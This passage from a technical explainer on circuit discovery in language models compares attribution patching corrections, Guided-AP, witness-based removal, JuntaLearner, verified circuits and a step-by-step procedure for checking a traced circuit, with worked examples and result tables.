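Suppose y = a³ and patching lowers a from 2 to 1, so δ = −1. The output changes by 1 − 8 = −7. The slope at a = 2 is 12, so attribution patching estimates a change of −12, an error of 5. The second derivative there is also 12, so the correction adds ½ × 12 × δ² = 6. This gives −6, an error of 1, with a reliability score of 6/12 = 0.5. Splitting the change into two equal steps and correcting each gives −6.75, an error of 0.25. The upper bound on the remaining error is inversely proportional to the square of the number of steps.

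The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia 410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual prompts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
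| Gemma 2 9B, factual prompts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

In Pythia 410M, patching changed the activations so much that a single correction overshot. On factual prompts, the correction hardly helped. Averaging the slope along the path becomes exact with enough points, but with ten points it still left an error of 41% on such prompts in Gemma 2 2B. The missing second-order term therefore cannot be the main problem there.

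Zhang and Wang recommend screening all components with attribution patching and correcting only those with a high reliability score. For example, head 4.11 of GPT-2 small, one of the previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, has the 7th-largest true effect. Attribution patching underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks the head 27th, so a circuit of 20 heads would leave it out. The head's reliability score is 1.32, and the correction moves it up to 12th.

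The score produces many false alarms. In a test on Pythia 410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. Out of 1,000 components, it would flag 400, including 144 with errors that large, and miss about 18 more with errors that large. The choice of threshold also matters. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting components that scored above 0.1 achieved 97% of the possible improvement with 28% of the computation. In a broader test on three models, correcting those above 0.3 lowered the median error by only 10–30%.

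On Pythia 410M, the correction took about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. Zhang and Wang keep the time this low by computing Hδ once for all components together and then reading off each component's share. That share includes the component's interactions with everything else that changes, so it can differ from the correction for patching the component alone.

The correction can also fail where the output is flat. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 5, where x falls from 7 to 0, the slope and second derivative are both zero at 7, so the corrected estimate is still zero. With five steps, the corrected estimate is 4.2, the same as averaging the slope gives.

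### Learning from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that the errors of attribution patching often have the same sign for many components on a prompt. Their method, Guided-AP, uses this to correct components that nobody has measured:

1. Estimate every component's effect with attribution patching.
2. Patch a small sample of components, spread evenly from the smallest estimates to the largest, and calculate the error of each estimate.
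3. Add the median error to the estimates of all unmeasured components.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates.

If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the method adds 0.03 to the other estimates. Using the mean error would add 0.20 instead, mostly because of one unusual component.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on MLP layers of Gemma 2 9B, which have 14,336 neurons each. With 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP had a 17–26% lower average error than a method that used the same amount of time only to patch the components with the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. When they calculated the median error from the components with the largest estimates instead, the average error nearly doubled on two of three tasks.

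Both methods already identified nearly all of the ten largest effects, so Guided-AP would rarely change the top of a short trace. It should help more when an effect is spread across many neurons, because small errors with the same sign add up. An error of 0.001 in each of 14,000 neurons totals 14.

Guided-AP can also learn each component's typical error from earlier prompts and correct for it on new prompts, without exact measurements on the new ones. On factual prompts, this correction reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% in two Qwen models, but on IOI in Qwen2.5 7B it increased the error by 52%. Where the correction helped, the researchers estimate that an analysis would need 500–2,700 prompts to save as much computation as learning the errors took.

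Neither method measures joint effects, so even perfect estimates of single effects would miss the redundancy in y = min(1, a + b). Zhang and Wang's formula could include a term for each pair of components, but the number of extra calculations would grow with the square of the number of components.

### Stopping other components from compensating

One way to measure the effect of a component that has a backup is to hold the backup still. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the term "witness" for a later component that keeps its normal value while the researcher removes something else. For a set of components M and witnesses W, the removal effect becomes

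Y(a, M(a), W(a)) − Y(a, M(a′), W(a))

where a and a′ are again the normal and counterfactual prompts. In the network with the dormant backup, b = ReLU(1 − a), holding b at 0 means that removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0.

The same thing happens in the IOI circuit. Without witnesses, the backup name movers had a removal effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14, so the backups looked more important. With witnesses, the name movers had an effect of 1.16 and the backups 0.60. These last two figures are averages over many choices of witnesses, because a researcher rarely knows in advance which components will compensate.

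If someone actually removed the name movers, the rest of the model would respond, so the larger effect does not describe what would happen. Witnesses also block responses other than those of the backups. When the name movers are gone, the negative name movers suppress "Mary" less, and holding the negative name movers at their normal values prevents this change too.

Holding every later component fixed would reduce the removal effect to the component's direct contribution to the output, minus its contribution on the counterfactual prompt. Name movers would look important, but the S-inhibition heads, which work by steering the name movers, would seem to do almost nothing. Witnesses can therefore repair a ranking that compensation has distorted, but using too many hides the indirect effects that interventions are meant to measure.

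Witnesses do not help in y = min(1, a + b) either, because when one input is removed, the other stays at 1 anyway. Only removing both inputs together shows their effect on y.

### Learning which sets to remove

JuntaLearner, the method that Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared with MAttr, learns which sets do the most damage. It works as follows for attention heads:

1. Give every head the same starting score.
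2. Draw several sets of k heads at random, favouring heads with higher scores.
3. Switch each set to its counterfactual values and measure how much the logit difference falls. If desired, choose some later heads as witnesses and hold them at their normal values.
4. Use gradients to raise the scores of heads that make a set more damaging.
5. Repeat with smaller sets once the leading heads stop changing. In GPT-2 small, k goes from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1.
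6. Rank the heads by their total gradients over the whole run, with a cap so that no single step can dominate.

The large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and the small ones help separate the effects of the heads within a set.

The researchers measure necessity with "kill", the loss from removing a circuit divided by the loss from removing all candidate components. Based on the earlier figures, kill for the published IOI circuit is 4.75 / 3.68 = 1.29.

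A high kill can mean that the circuit contains heads that every task depends on, so a second measure, "net", subtracts the average damage to other tasks. It caps kill at 1 and counts an improvement on another task as zero damage. If a set of heads has a kill of 0.9 on IOI and 0.1, 0.3, 0 and −0.2 on four other tasks, its net is 0.9 − (0.1 + 0.3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.8.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared rankings on five tasks in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.1 8B. To favour small circuits, they averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so the step from one head to two counts as much as the step from 10 to 20. Values above 1 count as 1. These are the averages over all 15 combinations:

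| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact removal effects of single heads, with signs | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact removal effects of single heads, by absolute size | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| EAP, with signs | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
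| EAP-IG, with signs | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is nearly tied with a ranking by exact single effects. The best settings do better, but the researchers chose them using the same scores shown in the table. Keeping the signs of single effects made a bigger difference than learning from sets, partly because kill rewards removing components that help, while a ranking by absolute size also removes those that hurt.

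Witnesses helped little. None of the three default settings uses them, and holding all later heads at their normal values lowered all three measures in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Qwen3, it raised the net measure but lowered the other two. Shrinking the sets was more useful. In every model, it gave better predicted scores than training on single heads throughout.

The net scores also reveal circuits that are too general. In Qwen3, EAP-IG with signs matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three. Its top heads were mostly the same across tasks, so removing them damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the one under study.

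JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads. On the slowest task for Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads, it took 14–16 minutes, while measuring every head exactly took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models, it was 2–8 times slower than exact measurement, so there is little reason to use it on GPT-2 small.

Yan and colleagues found a larger benefit from choosing whole sets. They studied gender bias by replacing heads' attention weights with those from a prompt with a different pronoun. Their score is the relative increase in the probability of an anti-stereotypical continuation compared with a stereotypical one, so 0.2 means that the ratio rose by 20%. They compared the following ways of choosing heads:

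| Method | GPT-2 medium, 10% of heads | GPT-2 medium, 40% of heads | Time for GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.2 1B, 10% of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 0.138 | 0.173 | 7 minutes | 0.322 |
| Largest single effects | 0.191 | 0.205 | 3 minutes | 0.279 |
| Adding the best head one at a time | 0.208 | 0.237 | 357 minutes | Not tested |
| Learned mask | 0.203 | 0.233 | 2 minutes | 0.752 |

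In GPT-2 medium, tested on WinoGender, choosing the components with the largest individual effects achieved 92% of the score of a much slower step-by-step search, for sets of 10% of the components. In Llama, tested on a different dataset, WinoBias, the same method did worse than the best random set. How well individual effects guide the choice of a set can therefore differ between models.

The step-by-step search is slow because it tests every remaining head each time it adds one. Choosing 154 of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads takes 47,355 tests (384 + 383 + … + 231). That is about 123 times as many as testing each head once, and the measured time was about 129 times as long.

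### Proving that a circuit is faithful

All these methods test a limited number of prompts and replacement values. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* describes how to prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the full network's over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values. The first guarantee covers every input in a small region around some examples. The second covers replacing components outside the circuit with any values they can take on inputs in such a region.

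To prove this, the researchers join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network. A program called a verifier calculates bounds on the difference between the two outputs. If the bounds stay within the tolerance, the guarantee holds for every input and replacement value in the region.

The networks were tiny image models with 31 neurons or with 8, 48 or 72 filters. Finding a circuit with either guarantee took 3 to 90 minutes on average, compared with less than a second when the search checked only sample images. The circuits with the guarantee on inputs all stayed within the tolerance throughout the region, while only 9.5–46.5% of those from the faster search did. The proven circuits had just a few more components. But each proof covers only small changes to three images, and current verifiers cannot handle large models.

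The paper also shows why removing components one at a time is a poor test of whether a circuit contains superfluous ones. Its example uses XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output is v₁ XOR v₂ XOR v₃, where v₁ = x₂ and v₂ = v₃ = x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Removing any one component gives the wrong answer on some inputs, so all three seem necessary. But v₂ and v₃ can be removed together, because v₁ alone gives the right answer.

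An algorithm that removes components one at a time can get stuck at such a circuit, even if it repeats the search until it can't remove any single component. Repeating the search takes up to about n² proofs for n components. A single pass of n proofs is enough if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The paper proves that this condition holds when a circuit has both guarantees and the range of replacement values includes every value that occurs in the input region and every combination of values from different inputs.

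Such a circuit can still be incomplete. In y = min(1, a + b), with a = 1, a circuit containing only a is faithful for every b from 0 to 1, so a search for the smallest circuit has to drop b.

### A procedure for checking a trace

A researcher who has a greedy trace can check for most of these problems without a full search. Suppose the trace keeps n = 20 of GPT-2 small's heads, and the researcher has one normal and one counterfactual prompt.

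1. Keep the sign of every contribution, and add up each component's signed paths to the output before ranking.
2. Run the model on both prompts, then measure the removal and restoration effects of each head in the trace.
3. Remove all 20 heads together, and compare the loss with the sum of the separate losses.
4. Trace the output again in the run without these heads, and look for heads whose contributions have grown. Remove the new heads alone, then together with the original 20.
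5. Remove 100 random sets of 20 heads, chosen from the same layers as the traced ones.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can miss | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signs | Cancelling paths and suppressing heads | Heads with no contribution | 0 |
| 2. Both effects | Contributions that are the same on both prompts, and heads that depend on others | Heads outside the trace | 2 + 2n = 42 |
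| 3. Joint removal | Redundancy within the trace | Backups outside the trace | 1 |
| 4. Second trace | Dormant backups | Gates that contribute nothing | 2 |
| 5. Random sets | A trace that is no better than chance | Missing parts of the mechanism | 100 |

The total is 145 forward passes, about as many as removing every head once would take. Step 4 needs only two because the second trace uses the run from step 3.

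In step 2, a removal effect without a restoration effect suggests an AND arrangement, and the opposite pattern suggests an OR. If both effects are near zero, the head may contribute equally on both prompts, or it may have a dormant backup, as in the network with b = ReLU(1 − a). Only step 4 separates these cases, because b appears in the second trace with a contribution of 1.

In step 3, a joint loss larger than the sum of the individual losses points to redundancy, as in y = min(1, a + b). A smaller joint loss suggests that the components depend on one another. For example, removing both the signal and the gate in y = ReLU(5s − 100(1 − g)) lowers y by 5, the same as removing either one. If a trace contains both arrangements, they can offset each other and make the joint loss look additive. Testing all pairs of the 20 heads would help separate the two arrangements, but would take 190 more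 runs.

Step 3 would not have revealed the backups in the IOI circuit, because the effects of the three name movers looked almost perfectly additive in Gong and colleagues' experiments. A second trace would have been more informative, since the backups' direct contribution nearly tripled when the name movers were removed. Layer normalisation can cause some of this growth, so confirming a backup requires the removals at the end of step 4. Conditional Co-Ablation measures changes in effects instead of contributions, but it requires two removals for each of the other 124 heads, or 248 runs.

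Step 5 is a fairly weak test because most heads do little on any one task. A trace no better than a random set would have about a 1% chance of doing more damage than any of the 100 random sets, but a trace can easily pass and still leave out half of the mechanism. A stricter version compares the trace with the best of 1,000 random sets, which the heads with the largest single effects failed to beat in Llama 3.2 1B. Removing the traced heads on a few unrelated tasks also helps show whether they are specific to this one.

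None of these steps reliably finds a gate that the trace has left out. To find one, the researcher can remove each of the other 124 heads once, which brings the total to 269 runs. Attribution patching takes fewer runs and can serve as a first screen. It greatly overstated the gate's effect in the earlier example, but a high estimate is enough to put a gate on the list of components to patch. A gate with its own backup would still go unnoticed.
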